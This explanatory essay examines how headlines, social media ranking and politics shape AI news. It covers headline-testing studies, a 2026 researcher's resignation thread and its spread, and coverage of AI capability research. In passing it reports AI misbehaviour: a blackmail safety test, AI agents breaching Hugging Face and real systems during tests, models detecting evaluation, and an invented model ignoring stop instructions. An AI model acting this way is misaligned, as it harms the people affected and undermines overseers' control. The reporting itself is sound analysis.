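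Shulman and colleagues scored headlines for simplicity, based on how common the words were, readability, formality and character count. Simpler headlines tended to get more clicks in 7,371 Washington Post tests and 22,664 Upworthy tests, but the correlations were tiny, at 0.055 for the Post and 0.022 for Upworthy, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Gligorić and colleagues, who used only a standard readability score, found no clear effect of simplicity at Upworthy.

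A survey experiment by Shulman and colleagues found a much larger effect. They asked 524 people to choose one headline to read from a list of ten. Some of the headlines were rewritten to be simple for one group and complex for the other, and the rest were controls. In the simple group, 177 of 255 people chose one of the rewritten headlines, compared with 113 of 254 in the complex group. The result suggests that people pass over difficult headlines, although choosing from a list in a survey isn't the same as clicking on the news.

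The researchers then gave the same task to professional writers, about half of them current or former journalists. The writers did not favour the simple versions, and when they tried to pick the winners from six pairs of headlines in real Post tests, they did no better than chance. Editors who judge readers this poorly have a good reason to trust the tests over their own judgment.

Simplifying a headline about AI safety research can make it less accurate, because editors will be tempted to cut clumsy phrases such as "in a simulated environment" and "under adversarial conditions". Several headlines about Claude Opus 4's blackmail test left out conditions like these.

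An editor can also make people curious by leaving information out of a headline, which publishers call a "curiosity gap". Earlier experiments on curiosity gaps had produced contradictory results. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) suspected in *When curiosity gaps backfire* that a moderate amount of detail works best. They scored headlines by how concrete their words were. On their scale, "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62, while the names of people, places and organisations always score 5.

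Their analysis of 8,977 comparisons from Upworthy supported the theory. When the headlines in a test were very vague, the more concrete ones got more clicks, but when they were already concrete, further detail reduced clicks. For the most concrete headlines, the researchers' model predicted a click rate of 1.17% for a vaguer version and 1.06% for a more specific one. More detail helped in the range containing 8.7% of the tests and hurt in the range containing 50.9%. Upworthy's editors therefore had more to gain by removing detail than by adding it, although the site's readers may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines.

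None of these studies reported separate results for stories about AI, so applying their numbers to headlines about AI safety research is a guess. Upworthy's headlines were mostly about everyday life and entertainment, and the Post's tests ended less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Robertson and colleagues found that negative words had their strongest effect on stories about government and the economy, which may be the closest match to AI news in their data.

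### One finding, three headlines

An invented example shows how much the effects might matter. Suppose researchers give a new AI model a simulated task and tell it to stop halfway through. It carries on in 12 of 100 tests, compared with 30 for the previous model. All three headlines below are accurate.

| Headline | Click rate | Readers per million people shown the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation quantifies language model's noncompliance with termination instructions | 2.0% (assumed) | 20,000 |
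| New AI model kept working when told to stop in 12 of 100 tests | 2.1% (assumed) | 21,000 |
| New AI model failed to stop when told to in a worrying 12 of 100 tests | 2.2% (calculated) | About 21,980 |

The gap between the technical headline and the plain one comes from an illustration by Shulman and colleagues, because their correlations don't convert directly into click rates. They calculated that raising the click rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would bring the Washington Post over 200,000 more readers, assuming each of its 70 million monthly visitors considered three stories. The third headline adds two negative words, "failed" and "worrying". Applying the 2.3% increase from Robertson and colleagues once for each word gives 21,000 × 1.023 × 1.023, or about 21,980 readers.

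The worrying headline therefore gets about 980 more readers than the plain one and 1,980 more than the technical one. About half of its advantage over the technical headline comes from simplicity, not alarm. None of the three mentions that the previous model did worse. "Better AI model stops when told to in 88 of 100 tests, up from 70" would show the improvement, but it contains a positive word, so by the same method it would get about 210 fewer readers than the plain headline.

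Even if worrying headlines have an advantage of less than 5% in clicks, an outlet can end up publishing mostly worrying ones, because an editor who tests two headlines then shows the winner to everyone. If a website showed the plain and worrying headlines to 10,000 people each, the worrying one would get more clicks in about 68% of such tests. With 100,000 people each, it would win about 93% of the time. An outlet that tested 200 AI stories a year this way, and always used the winner, would choose the more worrying headline for roughly 137 to 187 of them.

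The headlines in real tests usually differ in many ways at once. Gligorić and colleagues built a statistical model that considered emotional words, length, readability, pronouns and articles such as "a" and "the", and it picked the winning headline only 54.4% of the time. The pressure to use negative words in a real newsroom must therefore be much weaker than in the example. But over thousands of tests, it would still push headlines in the same direction, and editors who noticed which kinds of headline kept losing might stop writing them.

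### Sharing without reading

A headline that loses a click test can still spread well on social media. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman's 2012 study of heavily shared New York Times articles found, in Gligorić and colleagues' summary, that articles expressing positive or "high-arousal" emotions were more likely to become popular. High-arousal emotions are agitating ones, such as anger and fear, but not sadness. This is almost the reverse of what Robertson and colleagues found for clicks, and they suggested that the difference might arise because clicking is private and sharing is public. People who share a story are also showing others something about themselves.

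Studies disagree about whether good or bad news is shared more. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found an advantage for bad news, while Berger and Milkman found one for good news. Fear may help an AI story spread even if it doesn't attract clicks, but nobody seems to have tested this on AI stories.

Many people share articles without opening them. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of shares, the person hadn't opened the link first. NJIT's *Most Facebook News Links Are Unread by Users Sharing Them, Study Finds* put the total at about 80 billion such shares over four years. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects at Penn State, told the university that he was very surprised, because he had assumed that people read and thought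 about what they shared.

The data covered only Facebook, and people shared without clicking more often when the content was politically extreme or matched their own views. Some may have read the article elsewhere before seeing the link. Even so, if people treat AI stories similarly, many who share a headline about a safety test have never seen the test conditions described in the article. Their friends then see the headline as a recommendation from someone they know.

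### Falling traffic and revenue

Publishers are competing for clicks while many of their usual sources of readers shrink. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, measured this decline in its annual report, *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), using Chartbeat data from more than 2,500 news sites. Visits from Google search fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. In the three years before the report, visits from Facebook fell by 43% and visits from X by 46%.

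The one-year fall in search traffic may exaggerate the long-term trend. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reported that search visits had fallen by only 21% since May 2023. If both figures end in the same month, search traffic was about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. The US held a presidential election that November, and people presumably searched for more news than usual.

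Publishers often blame Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above some search results, for lost clicks. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed almost 69,000 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, 8% of searches with a summary led to a click on an ordinary result, compared with 15% of searches without one. People clicked a source inside the summary only about 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of those without, according to Truthout.

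Pew's comparison doesn't prove that the summaries caused the whole difference, because Google doesn't show them at random. It may be more likely to show one for a simple question that needs no further reading. The Reuters Institute also said it wasn't clear how much of the fall in search traffic was due to AI Overviews, and that Google had largely kept them away from "hard news". Publishers of weather, TV guides and horoscopes were more likely to have lost traffic. A story about an AI breach might therefore lose few readers directly, but its publisher may have relied on revenue from those other pages to help pay for the reporting.

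News executives surveyed by the Reuters Institute expected search traffic to fall by another 43% over three years. The publisher who wrote in Truthout presented this as a forecast for 2026 alone, which made the expected decline look much faster. He is suing OpenAI and so has an interest in the subject, but his claim that lost visits cost nonprofit outlets donations as well as advertising is plausible.

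Losing search traffic could make headlines more sensational. Somebody who searches for "Hugging Face breach" already wants to read about it, but somebody scrolling through a feed needs a reason to stop. As search declines, publishers may depend more on readers they have to persuade. But they may also decide that competing for clicks isn't worthwhile. In the survey, far more executives planned to increase original investigations and explanatory journalism than to reduce them. More planned to cut general news than to expand it, often because they expected chatbots to supply it. Publishers may not carry out these plans, though, and investigations are more expensive to produce than headlines.

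### When clicks matter less

Subscriptions give publishers a reason to care about what happens after the click. In the same survey, 76% of respondents named subscriptions or membership as an important source of revenue, compared with 68% for display advertising. Upmarket publishers with many subscribers and direct visitors were more confident about their prospects. A reader who feels tricked by a headline can cancel the following month, which a 20-minute headline test can't detect.

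Subscriptions don't remove the incentive to chase clicks, because a reader who never opens an article is unlikely to pay for more of them. The Washington Post sells subscriptions and still ran thousands of headline tests. These tests would have done little damage if the Post rejected misleading headlines beforehand, which it may have done. The damage depends on which headlines editors allow into the test, and none of these studies measured that.

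Upworthy is a poor model for most newsrooms. It chose stories for their potential to go viral, and its readers had come to a site known for clickbait. Robertson and colleagues also found that headlines from later in the archive got fewer clicks, and suggested that the style had worked best while it was new. Facebook eventually changed its ranking system to show people less clickbait. However, Upworthy presented itself as a positive outlet, and negative words still helped its headlines get clicks.

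A click is also weak evidence of what a reader thinks. Robertson and colleagues noted that their results did not show that readers felt worse after choosing negative headlines. A person might click on "AI model failed to stop" because it sounds frightening or because it sounds like nonsense. People who click can at least read that the AI test was a simulation. If 2% of readers click, the other 98% see only the headline, and a headline test doesn't measure what they take from it. An outlet could therefore choose the headline that gets the most clicks while misleading the much larger number of people who never open the article.

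### Should sources have a say?

Some people in the AI safety community think researchers should make an accurate headline a condition of giving an interview. They believe that reporters can influence headlines when they care enough to try, and that headlines would match their articles more closely if enough sources insisted.

Critics of this idea reply that the reporter usually can't make such a promise. They also doubt that managers at a newspaper like the New York Times would give up, say, 20% of its social media clicks to get interviews with one small community. They would prefer to embarrass outlets publicly, perhaps with an automated account that compares each headline with its article and posts about the misleading ones. A newspaper's reputation with its own readers matters more to it than a few lost interviews. However, the software would sometimes misjudge a headline and spread false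 claims.

The 20% was hypothetical, and the experiments suggest that an outlet would usually lose a much smaller share of its readers by running a more careful headline. In the worked example, the outlet loses less than 5% of its readers by removing both negative words. Even the most extreme comparison by Aubin Le Quéré and Matias involved a loss of about 10%. However, the critics are probably right about bargaining power, because outlets can replace most researchers with other sources.

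Giving sources a veto over headlines would also set a bad precedent. If alignment researchers could remove "rogue", AI companies would want the same right to remove words like "breach", and they could insist on it more effectively because reporters need access to their executives and unreleased models. Approving a headline in advance would also achieve little, since an outlet may test four or five versions and keep the one that performs best.

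A smaller request seems more reasonable. A researcher can give the reporter one plain sentence with the setting and frequency, ask the reporter to pass it to whoever writes the headline, and ask for a correction if the published headline is false. The outlet keeps control of the headline, and the headline writer gets something short to work from. In the example, the plain headline included the frequency and still attracted more readers than the technical one.

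## How one post became the main news story

An editor who tests two headlines has already decided to run the story, whereas social media software selects posts separately for each user by predicting which ones that person will react to.

Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023. Each time someone opened the feed, the software collected about 1,500 recent posts, roughly half of them from accounts the person did not follow. It estimated the chance that the person would like each post, repost it, reply to it and so on, multiplied each chance by a fixed weight, and added up the results. Posts with higher totals appeared nearer the top. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5.

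Suppose a user has a 2% chance of liking a calm post, a 0.5% chance of reposting it and a 0.1% chance of replying. The post scores (0.02 × 0.5) + (0.005 × 1) + (0.001 × 13.5), or 0.0285. A provocative post that the user is half as likely to like, equally likely to repost and five times as likely to reply to scores 0.0775, so it appears higher in the feed. X has since rebuilt the system and these weights are out of date, but X still ranks posts by predicted reactions.

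*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter's software picked for users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The posts the software picked were more emotional and more hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer its choice of political posts.

Wording also seems to affect what people choose to share. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets. In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) repeated the analysis on other sets of tweets and got inconsistent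 results. They also found that the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet could predict how far it spread, which shows how easily such a method can mislead. Brady and Van Bavel (2021) then pooled 27 datasets and estimated an increase of about 13% per word. The association is probably real, but it varies a lot between topics and doesn't show that the words caused the sharing.

### What Jacob Coxon wrote

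Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

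Much of the thread was about why people build something they fear. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, translated it at length. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but thought they had to build the technology first because nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic that US companies could agree on a slower pace, especially after the Hugging Face breach. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

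The thread described no experiment and cited no paper. In its most quoted sentence, Coxon said that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that senior people toned this down for the press. He had just worked at both companies, so he was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, but much less qualified to judge whether they were right. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change.

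Short accounts tended to present Coxon's report of what people believed as a prediction. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* described the thread as Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Kleine Zeitung, an Austrian newspaper, opened with the same prediction in quotation marks. Yeniçağ's headline referred to a blood-curdling confession but kept the point that this was something people believed.

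The change was only slightly unfair to Coxon, because he shares the fear. He told the Wall Street Journal that events could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But the change affects what counts as confirmation, because a colleague who answers "yes, we do believe that" confirms what Coxon wrote but gives no evidence that AI will kill anyone.

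### From the thread to the evening news

The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon on 8 September, 18 minutes before the thread appeared, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026). The thread went up at about 5 p.m. San Francisco time, judging by the posting time that X encodes in each post's number. Within ten minutes, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, had shared the thread with his 50,000 followers.

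Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the thread appeared. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the reply at length and pointed out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake.

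On 9 September, Coxon gave interviews to Fox News and Axios. In *Scoop*, published by Axios, Mills (2026) reported that Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views about 23 hours after he wrote it.

By 10 September, politicians were reacting. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Sanders had started work on the bill before Coxon resigned.

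On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to control how fast AI advances. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind supported him, as did Elon Musk. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo thought they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban, while Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". By 13 September, the post had 169 million views.

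On 14 September, AI was the top story on the evening newscasts of ABC, NBC and CBS, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026).

Later counts were only slightly above 170 million, so the post had almost stopped spreading before the networks led with the subject. About two-thirds of its views came in the first day. From 12 September, reporters had a different, more conventional story to cover, as the heads of rival companies were publicly asking for a slower pace.

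X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, and can count the same person more than once. Kleine Zeitung nevertheless wrote that 171 million people had read the message. On 13 September the post had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or roughly one like for every 214 views and one repost for every 1,030.

### Why this post?

Lichtenberg reported that Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, which made a similar complaint about safety, drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's post had about 28 times as many. Moral language can't explain a gap that large. Even if each moral-emotional word raised reposts by 20%, and views rose in proportion, Coxon's first post would have needed 18 or 19 more of those words than Leike's, and it was only 39 words long.

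paddo argued that the post spread because people inside the companies confirmed it, and named four of them: Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks, Joe Benton, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Two of the four don't fit. Lichtenberg had called Benton an Anthropic safety researcher and quoted him calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But Benton had left in late August for METR, the evaluation group, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The same profile identified him as a teammate of Coxon's from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He still knew Anthropic well, but he was an old acquaintance who had already quit, not a serving employee. The blog also attributed his phrase to Marks.

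Pachocki's remark that this was a time for "extreme caution" came from an essay he published on the Sunday before the thread, not from a reply to Coxon, judging by RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* and Reporter.gr.

Hubinger's endorsement may well have helped the post spread, because he is senior and replied only 83 minutes after it appeared. Testing that would require knowing how fast the post was already spreading before he replied.

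The timing may have helped too, as Lambert suggested. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed another case of its models breaking into real systems during a test. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thought the public's fear was new but the message was not. That is possible, but views, like clicks, are weak evidence of fear.

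Luck probably mattered too. In a 2006 experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let thousands of people download songs while seeing what others in their group had downloaded. The same song could be a hit in one group and fail in another because small early differences grew. A feed that shows people what others have reacted to should behave similarly.

### What audiences could learn about the research

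Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about the future and said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The article included both statements, but the headline called him a "whistleblower". He rejects the word because he wasn't revealing company secrets and thought he was only repeating in public what AI researchers discuss in private. Someone who saw only the headline could easily have assumed he had exposed misconduct.

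The headline was about the shares he gave up, and his sacrifice does suggest he was sincere. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have become his. Critics put his time there at six weeks or less than two months, but the Washington Post reported, and Kleine Zeitung repeated, that he joined in May, which fits the four-month figure. He kept his OpenAI shares. None of these facts help anyone judge how likely extinction is.

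Television interviewers asked him how AI might kill people. He told CBS News that a sufficiently advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us", according to The Free Press Journal. On CNN he pointed to the Hugging Face breach. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) wrote that the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. The breach was relevant because it showed AI agents doing harm nobody had authorised, but several steps lie between breaking into a company and killing everyone. Viewers needed to hear which of those steps researchers have evidence for.

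Coxon came closest to a research finding when he told Mills that models detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Researchers have studied this, but critics of scheming research at the UK AI Security Institute dispute what the results mean. The article mentioned neither the studies nor the dispute. Reporter.gr went further, saying that the summer's cyberattacks had shown AI systems adopting malicious goals and trying to hide them from humans. But METR's investigators had found little sign of malice and only rare attempts to deceive people.

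Hubinger's reply was more informative than anything in the thread because it described the state of alignment research at a company that spends heavily on it. A good follow-up would have explained what a plan for superintelligence would need to contain and which parts are missing. But his estimate of more than 10% was easier to repeat, and it changed as people repeated it. He had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but this became "this decade", which ends about six years sooner, in the summary at the top of paddo's post. The Free Press Journal added that the estimate assumed no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, a condition that wasn't in Hubinger's sentence.

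Some accounts also understated how much Coxon had to say. Forlini (2026) complained in the headline of *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do about it. In his thread, Coxon proposed agreements between companies, raised a possible ban, and urged researchers to demand different conditions. He also told interviewers that he wasn't asking his former colleagues to quit. The complaint was still partly right, because he offered almost nothing that an ordinary reader could act on.

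### Was the spread coordinated?

Coxon planned for publicity. He told CNN that he had revised the thread several times with a friend and hoped it would go slightly viral, and he asked about ten people to share it. The Wall Street Journal interview must also have been ready beforehand. paddo called this an ordinary press embargo, and companies do the same with every new model.

Townhall (2026), a conservative site, listed further connections. Within 15 minutes, Kokotajlo and two people from AI policy groups had reposted the thread, and the 14th person to repost it worked for the funder Coefficient Giving. In 2022, Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation that has the same main donor as Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz. Townhall conceded that none of this necessarily disproved Coxon's claims.

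On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with "any third parties" on coming forward. "Not at all," he replied. Two weeks later the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been booking his interviews. DEY. represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, and works with the research institute he founded. Pirate Wires cited two unnamed sources and an email dated 9 September in which the firm tried to arrange an interview. Neither Coxon nor DEY. answered its questions.

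If that report is right, "not at all" was at best misleading, as RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) argued. Coxon's denial to the Washington Post was narrower. He said he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. The email doesn't contradict that, because it is from the next day.

The evidence for earlier planning is a claim that DEY. had booked interviews for Nate Soares, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, to coincide with the resignation. RedState reported this as fact. Pirate Wires had been more careful, attributing the claim to one source in its announcement, which SmokingJoe (2026) reposted on a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

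Some critics believe the resignation itself was part of a campaign. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher, described Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom who joined the industry and then picked an opportune moment to resign, though he accepted that Coxon's fear was sincere. Coxon had worried about AI for years, having read a well-known book on superintelligence at school. But a former colleague told Hindustan Times that Coxon was a "normal researcher", and a friend recalled failing to persuade him that he should leave pretraining because it might be dangerous. Someone who had joined to raise the alarm would probably have been easier to persuade.

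The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* extended the accusation to the July letter and the response to the Hugging Face breach, and blamed a network of effective altruists. It relied heavily on links such as shared donors, former employers and even an account on an effective altruism forum. People who have worked on the same unusual problem for a decade will have many links like these whether or not they are following a plan. Messages written before 8 September would be much better evidence of a plan.

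The safety network gave the post an early push, which could have helped it a lot on a platform that ranks by expected reactions. But that can't be the whole explanation, because much of the same network existed in February, when Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic drew only about a million views. Reporters who reached Coxon through DEY. should still have told their audiences so, as they should when a company's press office arranges an interview.

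### Did the networks promote panic?

Bonilla accused ABC and NBC of "echoing hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse" and the "Elitist Media" of a campaign to help the AI industry write its own rules. He writes for NewsBusters, which belongs to the Media Research Center, a conservative group whose stated mission is to combat falsehoods in the news media and defend "Judeo-Christian values". In *BROADCAST BIAS*, a Fox News opinion column, Graham (2026) compared the coverage to panic about global warming. Graham has long worked for the same group, so the two columns are not independent assessments.

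Bonilla's own comparison counts against a campaign by the media as a whole, since he praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. Leading with AI that evening was also easy to justify, because several of the most powerful people in the industry had just called for restraint and President Trump had dismissed the need for any guardrail except a strong and smart president. The argument that the coverage amounted to panic has to depend on what the newscasts told viewers. Someone could measure how much time each newscast gave to the evidence and to sceptics, and check whether it explained that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate.

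Ball, a science writer, made a better criticism. He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but thought the media were "ill-equipped to handle such claims", and was surprised that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger got his number. Linehan (2026) similarly complained in the Irish Times, in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

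A few writers did better. Stanciuc told readers on the first day that Hubinger's 10% figure was a personal estimate. Ball quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on the lax security behind the Hugging Face breach, which was more informative than the word "rogue". But he also called the extinction warnings "fantasies", and the lack of a calculation behind Hubinger's figure doesn't show that the true one is close to zero. Reporters can't settle that question before a deadline, but they can ask Hubinger what would make him raise or lower his estimate, then put his answer to a researcher who disagrees.

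### How politics changed the story

The first reactions crossed party lines. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* collected alarmed reactions from the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the left-wing broadcaster Krystal Ball and Alex Berenson, a writer popular on the right. Within days, sceptical writers gave quite different accounts of who was behind the alarm.

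| Writer or outlet | Kind of publication | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| RedState | Conservative news site | A communications firm and its progressive clients |
| Townhall | Conservative news site | AI safety donors and advocates, and AI companies' marketing |
| Bonilla | Conservative media monitor | Television networks |
| Tenbarge | Independent newsletter | Billionaires who profit from panic |
| Ball | British political weekly | AI companies and an unprepared press |

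Tenbarge (2026) wrote in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". RedState also attributed the story to rich people, but it listed the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundations and the Gates Foundation among the firm's clients and called them "left-wing institutional money". Asianet Newsable listed Timnit Gebru among the clients. Gebru is an AI ethics researcher and a prominent critic of the movement that Coxon's critics accused of running the campaign, so her inclusion makes the firm look less like a front for one cause.

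Townhall embedded a post claiming that the resignation was the start of an operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". It later called frightening people about AI "a genius marketing tactic" for the companies. These two explanations are hard to reconcile, because warnings that bring harsh regulation are poor marketing.

Conservatives did not all agree, either. Trump called the extinction fears a "hoax" in the same month that Cruz called the risk scary, and Fox News had given Coxon one of his first big interviews. These articles are a few prominent examples, so they can't show how common each version was. Whether the writer blamed donors, billionaires or the networks, the argument was mostly about who gained from the warning. Most of the articles didn't explain what alignment researchers had tried or why Hubinger thought it wasn't enough.

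## How claims about AI progress spread

How much danger people see in AI depends partly on how capable they think it is, and news about AI's abilities has swung between extremes. In the summer of 2025, two widely repeated reports suggested that AI models couldn't really reason and that companies were earning nothing from them. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcements suggested that AI had overtaken people at learning unfamiliar games and had settled a famous problem in mathematics. All four stories were based on real research, but readers often saw the striking claims without the conditions they needed to interpret them.

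### The puzzles that models couldn't solve

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models, the same kind as OpenAI's o1, on puzzles that the researchers could lengthen without changing the rules. For example, in the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river.

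Apple's 2025 paper "The Illusion of Thinking" compared pairs of similar models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, in which only one model reasoned before answering. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest ones. The Guardian reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in its headline. People who read only that headline or the paper's title would not have learned that reasoning helped on the medium puzzles.

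*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply, argued that the test itself caused some of the zeros. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 disks take 32,767. If a model needs about ten tokens (short chunks of text) to write each move, the 15-disk answer takes about 330,000 tokens, more than the models could produce in one response. Some of the river puzzles were also impossible. When the boat holds three, no sequence of crossings works for six or more pairs of travellers, so a model that failed to find one had made no mistake. The reply recommended letting models answer in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves, which would test whether a model knows the method without making it write out every step.

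These objections account for only part of the result. By the same estimate, a 10-disk answer needs only about 10,000 tokens, which fits in a model's response, and the models were already failing at around 10 disks. The reply isn't an authoritative correction either, since its human author thanked Anthropic's Claude Opus "for doing the bulk of the writing". The Apple paper is good evidence that the models of early 2025 made mistakes when they had to carry out long procedures in text. It couldn't show that reasoning models had reached a permanent limit, which is how many people would understand the word "illusion".

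### The 95% figure

Two months later, reporters covered *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. *The GenAI Divide* claimed in its summary that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return".

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Estrada (2025), in an early story for Fortune, reported a larger sample of 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees. The researchers counted a specialised AI tool as a success if users or executives credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and they looked for the financial return six months after the pilot. They described their figures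 as only "directionally accurate" because the figures came from interviews rather than company accounts. If the 5% success rate applies to the 52 organisations, two or three of them succeeded.

The 95% figure was also used inconsistently. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quoted a passage in which 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were earning millions and most of the rest had no measurable effect on profit and loss. But elsewhere in the MIT report, 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised tools, 20% had reached the pilot stage and 5% had put a tool into production. By those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the tool, and most of the 95% had never run one. "No measurable effect" is also a weaker claim than "zero return", since a company that hasn't measured an effect may still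 have one.

A day after Estrada's story, Fortune (2025) covered another of the report's findings, that workers at more than 90% of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without approval. Only 40% of companies had an official subscription. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors in England and Wales, repeated the report's example of a corporate lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month chatbot to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool her employer had installed. Her case makes the expensive tool look like a failed investment, but it hardly suggests that AI is useless, since she chose another AI product instead.

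The report offers some evidence that, in the first half of 2025, few companies could trace profits to specialised AI tools. It contains little evidence about what the models could do, and its sample is far too small and informal to support a figure as exact as 95%.

### 99.9% or 62.7%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, says people can solve all of the games. It scores players on whether they finish and how few actions they take.

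To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what information it keeps between them. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's model and carries over only the notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features that a developer built for its own model. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results from both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

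| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show the same model. It scored far better using the adapter with reasoning turned off than it did without the adapter at full reasoning effort.

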